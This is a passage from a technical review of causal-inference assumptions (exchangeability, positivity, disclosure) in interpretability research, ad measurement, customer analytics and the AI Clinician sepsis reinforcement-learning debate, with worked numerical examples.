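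The codebook puts the word "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The sentence about sentiment would therefore be an overstatement by two levels under the codebook but not an overstatement under the checklist. Hedging did not change the level, since the coders scored "may encode" the same as "encodes".

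Interventions and counterfactuals are also harder to tell apart for networks than for patients, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one internal value changed, which is called patching. Joshi and colleagues reply that patching doesn't supply the structural model a counterfactual needs, meaning a full account of what produces the outcome and what stays fixed. Arguably the network's own code is such a model. Their criticism is stronger for phrases like "the circuit", which suggest that no other set of components could do the job, because a successful patch doesn't establish this.

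Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They are right, because the coders compared the wording of claims with the type of method used and did not check whether the findings were correct. One paper they used to calibrate the coders described its results in very strong terms, and several groups had independently replicated those results.

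### Economics and commercial products

Economists have had longer to develop habits of disclosure. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2026) used a language model to extract claims from 44,852 working papers. They found that the average share of claims backed by a design such as a randomised trial or difference-in-differences rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. That share also doesn't measure how often the designs' assumptions held. The audits of machine learning papers each cover a single period, so they can't show whether that field is changing in the same way.

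They are also weak evidence about commercial products, since they cover research papers and companies may use different tools. Rehill counted 3,817 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity with programmers, for the causal package EconML and 968 for grf, the package most academics use for causal forests. Yet only one of the 133 papers reported using EconML. Companies can often test a prediction with a randomised experiment on their own customers, which would make some of the assumptions easier to defend, but the star counts don't show how often they do this.

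### Proposals for disclosure

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
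5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They apply these to a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and others, who used patching to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a set of components said to carry out a particular behaviour, in this case working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The revised paper would state that the circuit includes every route by which the network does the task, that patching does not switch on parallel routes, and that the score captures what matters about the behaviour. It would test at least the first two.

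The checklist from Joshi and colleagues is shorter. Researchers write down the estimand, the level of their evidence and the level their claim requires. If the evidence falls short, they run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternative explanations they have not ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

In medicine, the 2025 TARGET guideline covers how to report observational studies that emulate a target trial, meaning the randomised trial that would have answered the same question. Smit and colleagues found that only 30 of the 79 studies they reviewed fully reported the five parts of the target trial they checked, such as who was eligible and which treatments the study compared. In a study of corticosteroids for patients with Middle East respiratory syndrome, they could not tell which treatment plans the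 researchers were comparing.

Software could also remind researchers of their assumptions. *Causal clarity in statistical software* proposes that programs print the causal assumptions next to the estimates, in terms of the user's own treatment and outcome, and describes a program called CarefullyCausal that does so. These reminders might reach people who never read a guideline. Rehill found that users of causal forests largely copied the practice of the method's creators, whose package and tutorials make some analyses easier than others.

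### Objections to disclosure

Some interpretability researchers see their work as engineering and care more about whether a technique works than about causal theory. Lin and Liu answer that their rules apply only to papers with causal language, and that engineers can describe their results without it. But ordinary engineering results can be causal claims, such as "this edit makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests." If researchers compare the model with and without the edit on the same requests, they need few further assumptions to say how it changed the model's responses to them. They need more assumptions to claim that the edit will work on other requests, or that they have found the part of the network responsible for refusals.

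According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others take the related view that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail at the goal. This seems right, and it means that the choice of test task is an assumption researchers need to defend.

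Others think formal disclosure is premature for such a young field. Lin and Liu respond that they are only asking authors to write down what their own experiments already assume, not imposing a particular causal framework. But their coders often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, and conference reviewers would have to make the same judgement. Reviewers would probably need agreed examples of good and bad disclosure before conferences could enforce it.

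Some evidence supports the worry that disclosure would become a ritual. In the intensive care review, 34 studies mentioned exchangeability but reported no check of it. An experiment in automated auditing also shows that using the right terms proves little. Zhang, Xie and colleagues planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a made-up difference-in-differences study (*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, 2026). A keyword search program detected two of them, partly because the flawed versions still contained the expected terms. A system built on a language model, which judged whether the reported evidence was adequate, detected eight.

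That system isn't ready to replace reviewers. On 26 real economics papers, it gave no rating in about 40% of its assessments because it found no relevant evidence. In a trial on five papers, it rated the risk higher than human annotators did in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed. Zhang and colleagues intend it to point experts to possible weaknesses. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement is the best protection against boilerplate, because it is harder to write an empty sentence about what would prove you wrong than about what you assume.

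Loftus (2024), in *Position*, argues that authors have an incentive not to state causal claims outright, because doing so gives referees another assumption to criticize. Authors can instead report only a prediction, hint at a cause with a word like "drives", and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion, much as in the motte-and-bailey strategy that Grosz and colleagues describe. Loftus calls this outsourcing responsibility, but admits to having no direct evidence of how common it is.

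A disclosure rule could make this worse if it burdened only the authors who openly make causal claims. Lin and Liu's first requirement bans vague language to prevent this, but the ban would work only if reviewers also applied it to papers that say "encodes" or "drives". Loftus wants the same standard for everyone, under which authors shouldn't suggest causal conclusions without stating their causal assumptions and shouldn't be penalized for stating them.

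Loftus also argues that a causal model can be useful without being correct in every respect. Loftus draws on the statistician John Tukey, who distinguished conclusions, which should rarely need revising, from decisions, which people make so that they can act. A hospital that has to choose a policy this week could reasonably act on the estimate of −10 points without proving exchangeability, as long as it records its assumption that doctors chose by severity alone and changes the policy if that assumption turns out to be false.

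## No unmeasured confounding

A hospital that acts on the estimate of −10 points assumes exchangeability, $Y(a) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid L$, where $L$ is severity. This means that among patients with the same severity, the potential outcomes $Y(a)$ are independent of the treatment $A$. The recorded outcome $Y$ can still depend strongly on $A$, because treatment can affect it.

For the outcome without treatment, it requires that

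$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid A=0, L=l) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid A=1, L=l).$$

The left side is the death rate of untreated patients, and more records give a more precise estimate of it. The right side is the rate at which the treated patients would have died without treatment, which the records don't contain. The data are compatible with any value of the right side from 0 to 1, so they can neither confirm nor refute the equation. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, conclude that only experiments or prior knowledge of how the data arose can help. An experiment estimates the right side by randomly withholding treatment from people who would otherwise have received it. Online advertising platforms routinely run such experiments, which makes it possible to check how well adjustment works without one.

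### Advertising experiments with known answers

When an advertiser runs a "Conversion Lift" experiment, Facebook randomly splits the target audience into a test group and a control group. If the ad wins the auction for space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 of these experiments, run in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment had over 7 million users. Many experiments had several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all.

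Not everyone in a test group sees the ad, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to get the average effect among those who did. Suppose 1.08% of the test group buys something, against 1.00% of the control group, and 80% of the test group saw the ad. The effect on those who saw it is 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 percentage points. If 1.3% of them bought something, 1.2% would have done so without the ad, and the *lift* is 0.10/1.2, or about 8%. Of the people in the test group who did not see the ad, 0.2% must have bought something. Someone who compared them with the people who saw it would report a lift of 1.1/0.2, or 550%.

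Gordon and colleagues then set the control groups aside and tried to recover the lift from the test groups alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They used two methods to adjust for over 5,000 features of each user, including age, activity on Facebook, interests, earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

The first was *stratified propensity score matching*:

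1. Train a neural network to predict each user's probability of seeing the ad, the *propensity score*, from the features.
2. Sort the users into 100 bands, each one percentage point wide, by this score.
3. Within each band, subtract the purchase rate of users who did not see the ad from the rate of those who did.
4. Average the differences, weighting each band by the number of users in it who saw the ad.

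Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if exchangeability holds given all the features, it also holds given the propensity score, so an analysis can adjust for that one number instead of 5,000 features.

The other method was *double machine learning*:

1. Split the users into three parts. On two of them, train one network to predict exposure to the ad, $e(L)$, and another to predict purchases from the features and exposure. Write $g(0,L)$ for its prediction when the user has not seen the ad.
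2. In the third part, subtract $g(0,L)$ from the actual outcome of each user who saw the ad, and average the results.
3. Correct for errors in $g$ by using people who did not see the ad, since their outcomes without it are on record. Average their errors, giving more weight to those who resemble the exposed users, and subtract this from the average in step 2.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the three answers.

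With $n_1$ exposed users in the held-out part, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\Big[\sum_{A=1}\big(Y-g(0,L)\big) - \sum_{A=0}\frac{e(L)}{1-e(L)}\big(Y-g(0,L)\big)\Big].$$

The correction makes the answer less sensitive to small errors in either network, and the split keeps a network from making predictions about users it was trained on. But neither helps with a hidden confounder. The errors in step 3 come from people who did not see the ad, and they apply to the exposed users only if the two groups are exchangeable given the features.

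| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed statistically from the experimental results in 75% of the comparisons, and matching estimates did so in 89%. Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users, but not by enough. An advertiser could not correct the estimates by dividing them by a constant, because some were too high and others too low. Among the middle-step comparisons, ranked by experimental lift and split into tenths, the sixth tenth had a median lift of 21% in the experiments, while double machine learning estimated 116%. In the eighth tenth,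 the experiments gave 56% and double machine learning gave 23%.

### Why 5,000 features were not enough

A user sees an ad only if they visit Facebook while the campaign is running, and people who are online more also buy more online. The ad must also win an auction, and whether it wins depends partly on Facebook's constantly updated prediction of whether the user will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook therefore tends to show ads to people who were going to buy anyway.

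The researchers had a lot of data about each user, but most of it dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and they had Facebook's prediction only from the first auction. They did not have the state of each later auction, where the selection happened. Platforms typically don't keep that information, because billions of auctions run each day, with hundreds of data points each. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a data problem than a model problem, and they doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms, who generally have less data, could do better.

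Advertising is a hard case because the effects are small and an algorithm selects people who are likely to buy, so adjustment may not fail as badly in medicine. But the result does show that a long list of features is a poor argument for exchangeability if the list leaves out what drove the selection.

Later work on ad measurement uses experiments to correct the other methods. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), from the same team, trains a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict a campaign's effect from its features. On campaigns outside the training data, it explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual measure, which credits the last ad a customer clicked in the previous seven days. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) also uses experiments to calibrate this kind of credit, and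 *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) extends PIE from campaigns to individuals. However, *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) points out that experimental estimates can be too noisy to show whether an ad worked.

PIE also requires an assumption about campaigns that is much like exchangeability. Campaigns without experiments must resemble those with experiments after adjustment for the features in the model, but advertisers who choose to experiment may differ from those who don't.

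### Platform "A/B tests" without comparable groups

Platforms also offer "A/B tests", which compare two ads. The platform randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see, but its targeting algorithm then selects, separately for each ad, which eligible users see it. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) documented this *divergent delivery* in a 2018 test of recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the users who saw ads featuring a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads featuring a patrol officer. Gender is one of the few traits the platform reports to advertisers, so advertisers could not have corrected for differences in traits it doesn't report.

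Divergent delivery can make the more effective ad appear less effective. In a numerical example from Braun and Schwartz, an audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the "Words" ad has a larger effect than the "Numbers" ad on both groups.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of Quants among users who see it | 42% | 74% |
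| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |

Quants respond more to any ad, and the algorithm shows them the Numbers ad more often. If 57% of the users who saw each ad were Quants, the averages would be 23 for Words and 20 for Numbers.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, replied with far more data. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time. They compared the groups on 86 user characteristics, 72 of them taken from the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank ads. Only 0.16% of the differences between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations in 3,204 Lift tests, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

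The two teams therefore agree on the main fact. Burtch and colleagues consider divergent delivery intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how each ad will perform with the targeting it would get in practice. That combined performance is a reasonable estimand for someone choosing between two ads on Meta, but the wrong one for Detroit, which also wanted to learn what to print on its posters. Even for the advertiser, Meta's A/B tests don't establish which ad produces more extra sales, because they have no group without ads and count only the conversions Meta attributes to an ad.

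Burtch and colleagues found little sign of imbalance when every setting except the image was the same, the goal was to reach many people, and each user saw the ad about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests met these conditions, though a longer search found 17 more. Researchers outside the company often use the tool anyway, and Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that marketing studies keep mischaracterizing it.

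### Feature attributions read as effects

Companies often have no experiment, only a model that predicts which customers will leave. Greenwell and Schappler, in *The challenges and dangers of causally interpreting machine learning models*, write that data scientists are often asked to draw causal insights from such models. A common tool for this is SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's prediction for one customer and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. Sorting the inputs by the size of these *SHAP values* produces what looks like a list of "drivers".

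Suppose 1,000 customers are due to renew a subscription, and 250 are wavering while 750 are content. The sales team can tell them apart and gives most of its discounts to the wavering customers. A discount raises the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| Customers | Number | Renewals | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering, discount | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Wavering, no discount | 100 | 40 | 40% |
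| Content, discount | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Content, no discount | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| All with discount | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All without discount | 800 | 600 | 75% |

If the database doesn't record who was wavering, a model with the discount as its only input will predict 60% for customers with one and 75% for the rest. Its average prediction is 72%, so the SHAP value of the discount is 60 − 72 = −12 points for each customer who got one, and a chart of drivers would make discounts appear to reduce renewals. But cancelling them would lower renewals from 720 to 700, and giving everyone a discount would raise renewals to 800.

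Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against reading SHAP values as effects on customers in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation. They simulate a company whose data do not record how much each customer needs the product. Discounts get negative SHAP values although they make renewal slightly more likely, and customers who report more bugs seem more likely to renew.

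Double machine learning corrects one of the errors in the simulation. Advertising has no effect on renewal there, but the predictive model attributes one to it because the company advertises more to heavy users. Usage is in the data, and after adjusting for it and the other features, double machine learning finds no evidence of an effect ($p = 0.85$). It still estimates a large negative effect for discounts, because customers' need for the product is not in the data.

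Adjusting for every available column can also bias the estimate. In the same simulation, sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which make renewal more likely. Adjusting for those interactions removes part of the calls' effect from the estimate. Choosing which columns to adjust for therefore requires knowing which variables affect which.

### Comparisons of released AI models

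Researchers who study AI models face the same problem when they can't afford to train their own. Many collect published details of existing models, such as size, architecture and training data, and look for which of these correlate with high benchmark scores. Newer model families reach a given score with much less computation than older ones. Their architecture could explain this, but König and colleagues point out that developers have also changed the training data over the same years, increasingly to suit the tasks in the benchmarks. Calendar time is therefore a confounder, related to both the architecture and the score.

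Adjusting for the training data would help if developers disclosed it, but they often don't, even for models whose weights anyone can download. There are also few large models to compare. König and colleagues describe a workaround by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and others, who gave every model in their sample extra training on data relevant to the test task before comparing them. They wanted to show that training for the test is an important reason the newer models appear efficient. The extra training makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison then measures how well a model adapts to the task rather than how capable its original training made it.

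Exchangeability can also fail when developers publish results selectively. Some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. This makes their methods look better than those of a developer who tested one variant, even if the methods are equally good. Readers cannot detect this from records of the published models alone.

König and colleagues found that researchers studying released models had largely ignored these problems and seldom used causal inference methods. A team can avoid the confounding by training models that differ only in architecture, but this is too expensive at the largest scale, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

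### How strong a hidden confounder must be

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For example, suppose an advertiser's adjusted estimate is a lift of 24%, the median that double machine learning gave for final steps such as buying. This means that people who saw the ad bought at 1.24 times the rate of otherwise similar people who did not.

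Now suppose that the ad does nothing, and that some users were already shopping for the product, which nobody recorded. Let them be 80% of those who saw the ad and 40% of those who did not, and let them buy at $k$ times the rate of everyone else. The ratio between the two groups is then

$$\frac{0.8k+0.2}{0.4k+0.6}.$$

Setting this to 1.24 gives $k \approx 1.8$. An unmeasured trait that is twice as common among people who saw the ad, and that less than doubles their purchases, would fully explain the result. With $k \approx 1.55$, the true lift would be 5%, the median in the experiments.

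The 80% and 40% are guesses, but a formula that Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 avoids the need for them. For an observed ratio $R$ above 1, their *E-value* is

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)},$$

which is about 1.79 when $R = 1.24$. To explain the whole result, a confounder must be linked to both exposure and purchase by a ratio of at least 1.79, or by more to one if it is linked by less to the other.

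A large E-value isn't necessarily reassuring. Propensity matching gave a median lift of 173% for early steps, or $R = 2.73$, which has an E-value of 4.9. In many studies, a confounder that strong would seem implausible. But the median lift in the experiments was 29%, and for a campaign with those two figures, the hidden differences would have had to reach a ratio of about 3.7 to explain the gap. Researchers can use the E-value to see how much confounding they need to rule out, but they have to judge how much there is from what they know about the selection. An algorithm that targets likely buyers can produce a lot of it.

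### Using natural experiments

Another reply is to look for cases where something close to chance decided who got the treatment. Ad platforms hold some ads out of some auctions so that an advertiser's budget lasts, and Gordon and colleagues suggest using this as a source of randomness. When the budget ran low may then be the only reason one of two similar users saw an ad and the other didn't. This method requires the platform to record when it held ads out, and the effect estimated may not be the one the advertiser wants to know.

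Each kind of natural experiment replaces exchangeability with another assumption:

- In an *instrumental variable* design, a company might randomly email some customers to encourage them to try a feature. The email must affect renewal only by getting people to use the feature.
- *Difference-in-differences* suits a company that introduces a feature in one region before another. Without the feature, renewals in the two regions would have had to move in parallel.
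- *Regression discontinuity* uses a sharp cutoff, such as a discount for customers who spend over $5,000 a month. Customers just above and just below the line must be alike in other respects.

König and colleagues describe a study in which Pietro Lesci and others applied the last of these inside a single training run. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and its developers choose a cutoff that determines which pieces of words get their own token. Lesci's team compared pieces just above the cutoff with pieces just below it.

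These assumptions are often easier to defend than the claim that a dataset contains every confounder. A company knows whether it set the $5,000 line in advance, and it can check whether customers on either side had similar histories. But the comparison gives the effect of the discount on customers who spend about $5,000, and the company would need a further reason to expect the same effect on people who spend $500.

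## Positivity, or whether comparable cases exist

Positivity is the assumption that every kind of unit had some chance of each treatment. A company violates it by giving a discount only to customers who spend over $5,000 a month. The company has no record of smaller spenders who got the discount, so it can't compare small spenders with and without it, however much it knows about its customers.

The company's gap is *structural* because its rule excludes the missing cases, so more data will not supply them. Other gaps arise by chance. If doctors treat 80% of severe patients and a dataset contains only ten severe patients with diabetes, there is about an 11% chance that all ten were treated. A larger dataset would probably include some who were not.

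A structural gap can leave an effect unidentified even without confounding. Suppose the hospital treats all 500 of its severe patients, and 40% of them die. Their death rate without treatment could then be anything from 0 to 100%. If treatment lowers the death rate of mild patients by 10 points, as before, the average effect on all patients lies somewhere between −35 and +15 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also notes the philosophical difficulty of saying what a patient's outcome under a treatment would mean if she could never have received it.

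### Why more variables mean less overlap

Researchers usually guard against hidden confounding by adjusting for more variables. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the more researchers know about each unit, the better they can predict its treatment, and the fewer comparable units they have with the other treatment.

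For example, suppose that half of all units get a treatment, and that researchers record $p$ independent yes-or-no traits. Each trait is present in 55% of treated units and 45% of untreated ones. A trait that is present multiplies the odds of treatment by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and one that is absent divides them by the same number. A typical treated unit has 55% of the traits and lacks 45%, so its odds of treatment are

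$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{0.1p}.$$

| Traits recorded | Treatment probability of a typical treated unit | Share of units with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.999999998 | 0.2% |

With 1,000 traits, a typical treated unit had about two chances in a billion of going untreated. Comparing the groups one trait at a time would not reveal this, because no trait differs by more than 10 percentage points.

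Positivity technically holds in this example because no probability reaches 0 or 1. In *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024), McClean, Li and colleagues call this *weak* positivity and say it is enough for identification, given exchangeability and consistency. *Strong* positivity requires every probability to be at least some fixed distance from zero. The guarantees behind methods such as double machine learning depend on this stronger condition, which D'Amour and colleagues call *strict overlap* and write as $\eta \le P(A=1\mid L) \le 1-\eta$.

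They prove that strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the groups are of equal size, the average difference in means across the $p$ variables can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}.$$

Here $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix within a group. It is large when many variables move together, but for the independent traits above it stays at about 0.25 however many there are. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is about 13 points for 100 traits and 4 points for 1,000, so the 10-point differences in the example rule out that margin with 1,000 traits. Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee that the margin holds. With 100 traits, the differences are under the limit, but nearly half the units still fall outside the margin.

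Adjusting for many variables threatens positivity less if the variables are strongly correlated, because 1,000 columns may then contain little more information than ten. The same is true if treatment depends on only a few of them. Researchers can also reduce the problem by leaving out variables that predict treatment but have no other connection to the outcome, since exchangeability doesn't require them, but they need to know which variables those are.

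### The AI Clinician

Positivity becomes harder to satisfy when a treatment consists of many decisions in a row. The best-known example in machine learning concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and they vary widely in how much of each they give. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in hospital records:

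1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, which gives up to 18 decisions.
2. They grouped patients' measurements at each step into 750 states.
3. They sorted doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, or 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
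5. They computed the policy with the highest expected reward, where survival was worth +100 and death −100.

The team developed the policy on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. In the test records, the policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) states that such models have "immense potential to reduce mortality", from around 13% to around 5%.

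No patient had been treated by the policy, so the figure of 84.5 came from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a policy would perform from records of patients treated under another one. The AI Clinician's team used a form of importance sampling, which gives each patient's record the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The numerator of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the action $a_t$ that the patient received in state $s_t$, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would choose it. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates the new policy's value. This method applies inverse probability weighting to a sequence of decisions.

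If the new policy always picks one action in each state, a single disagreement between doctor and policy reduces a record's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each of 18 decisions. The share of records that match throughout is $0.5^{18}$, or about 4 in a million, so a researcher should expect no match in 79,073 admissions. A record that did match would be weighted as 262,144 patients.

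Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement between doctor and policy still cuts a record's weight to less than a two-thousandth of what it would have been with agreement, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either action. The estimate therefore still relies mainly on patients whose doctors almost always did what the policy recommends.

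### The critics and the reply

Three of the AI Clinician's creators had helped document these problems a few months before their own paper appeared. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained separate sepsis policies on records from the same Boston hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment the learned policy recommended. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state matched only 167 patients.

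The patients whose treatment matched a policy were also healthier. Under one estimator, never giving either drug looked better than every other policy, because the only matching records came from patients whose doctors had thought they needed neither. Weighting could have corrected this if the records had included some very sick patients who went untreated, since each would have counted for many others. Because such records were missing, the learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an approach that doctors had rarely or never tried.

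Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 candidate models its developers built, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argued that when a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something different.

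They also trained their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence because they used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that one patient's treatment under a different model is little evidence about their own model.

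The reply accepts that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but denies that the AI policy has the same problem, because that policy gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. An inflated score for one policy doesn't prove that another policy's score is inflated. But patients whose treatment happens to match a policy over many steps can differ from other patients whatever drugs the policy recommends, so the concern remains.

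The reply's most direct evidence on positivity is that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. These figures cover single decisions, and a sequence can be made up of fairly common decisions even if almost nobody received all of them. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem" and said the tool was not ready for clinical use.

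### Later evidence

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because sicker patients get more treatment and die more often. Their alternative gives doctors several options, estimates the confidence in each, and flags those that were rare in the training data.

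The ARISE FLUIDS trial has since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. It randomly assigned adults arriving at emergency departments with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. It enrolled 1,000 patients at 51 hospitals, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. The blog post *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* reports that the median patient in each group spent 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval for the difference: −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid in the lungs was less common in the early vasopressor group (0.6% against 5.0%). The trial makes a large benefit from the general strategy less likely, but it did not test doses tailored to each patient in intensive care.

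Planned tests of the AI Clinician have more modest aims. The registration in TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes running the system at two groups of British hospitals, first without showing doctors the results, then displaying its recommendations to see whether doctors find them acceptable. In a follow-up pilot with 64 participants, listed in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, senior doctors evaluate the system on real patients. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, the doctors say whether each suggested dose seems appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. Their agreement is useful to know, but it can't establish that patients would live longer if treated as the system recommends.

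Researchers still learn sepsis policies from old records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied steroid doses in 24-hour steps. Longer steps make it much more common for a patient's recorded treatment to match the policy, but the policy can't respond to changes during the day. Three days involve only three decisions, so if the record and the policy agreed on each decision half the time, one record in eight would match. The study used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, so the algorithm is less likely to choose an action merely because nobody has tried it.

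### How flexible models hide an empty region

When comparable cases are scarce, importance sampling gives a few records enormous weights, so analysts can at least see the problem. A model that predicts outcomes can extrapolate from other cases without any visible sign that comparable ones are missing.

Suppose doctors score severity from 1 to 10 and treat everyone who scores 7 or more. Among untreated patients, the death rate rises 5 points with each step in severity, from 5% at a score of 1 to 30% at a score of 6. Among treated patients with a score of 10, the death rate is 40%. A straight line fitted to the untreated patients predicts 50% at a score of 10 without treatment, so treatment appears to lower the death rate by 10 points. A decision tree predicts 30%, the rate at a score of 6, so treatment appears to raise it by 10 points. Both models fit the untreated patients perfectly, and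 testing them on held-out records can't show which is right at a score of 10, because those records also contain no untreated patients who scored 7 or more.

Gottesman and colleagues also estimated the value of their learned policy from a model of how patients move between states, and the result was implausibly high. A policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 50 on their scale, but the estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that value, the policy would have had to prevent every death and cut the average stay by more than half.

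One way to detect extrapolation is to find the smallest convex shape that contains all the untreated units and check whether each treated unit lies inside it, then repeat the check with the groups swapped. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which studied deaths from severe sepsis, describes this check and warns that data with many variables rarely pass it. Extrapolation is also a concern in experiments that push a neural network into internal states it never reaches by itself.

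### Looking for gaps

Most of the intensive care studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed never mention positivity, although researchers can check it in several ways. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends training a model to predict who gets the treatment. High accuracy means that the treated and untreated groups overlap poorly. D'Amour and colleagues show that if every treatment probability lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier can be right more than $1-\eta$ of the time. So if a classifier's true accuracy is 95%, some treatment probabilities must fall outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

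Low accuracy in predicting who gets the treatment is less informative. Tjandra and colleagues point out that the model may be too crude, and advise comparing several models on held-out data and asking the people who assign the treatment when they would never give it. Average accuracy can also hide a small group that never gets the treatment. If 5% of patients never get it and doctors toss a coin for the rest, the best classifier is right only 52.5% of the time.

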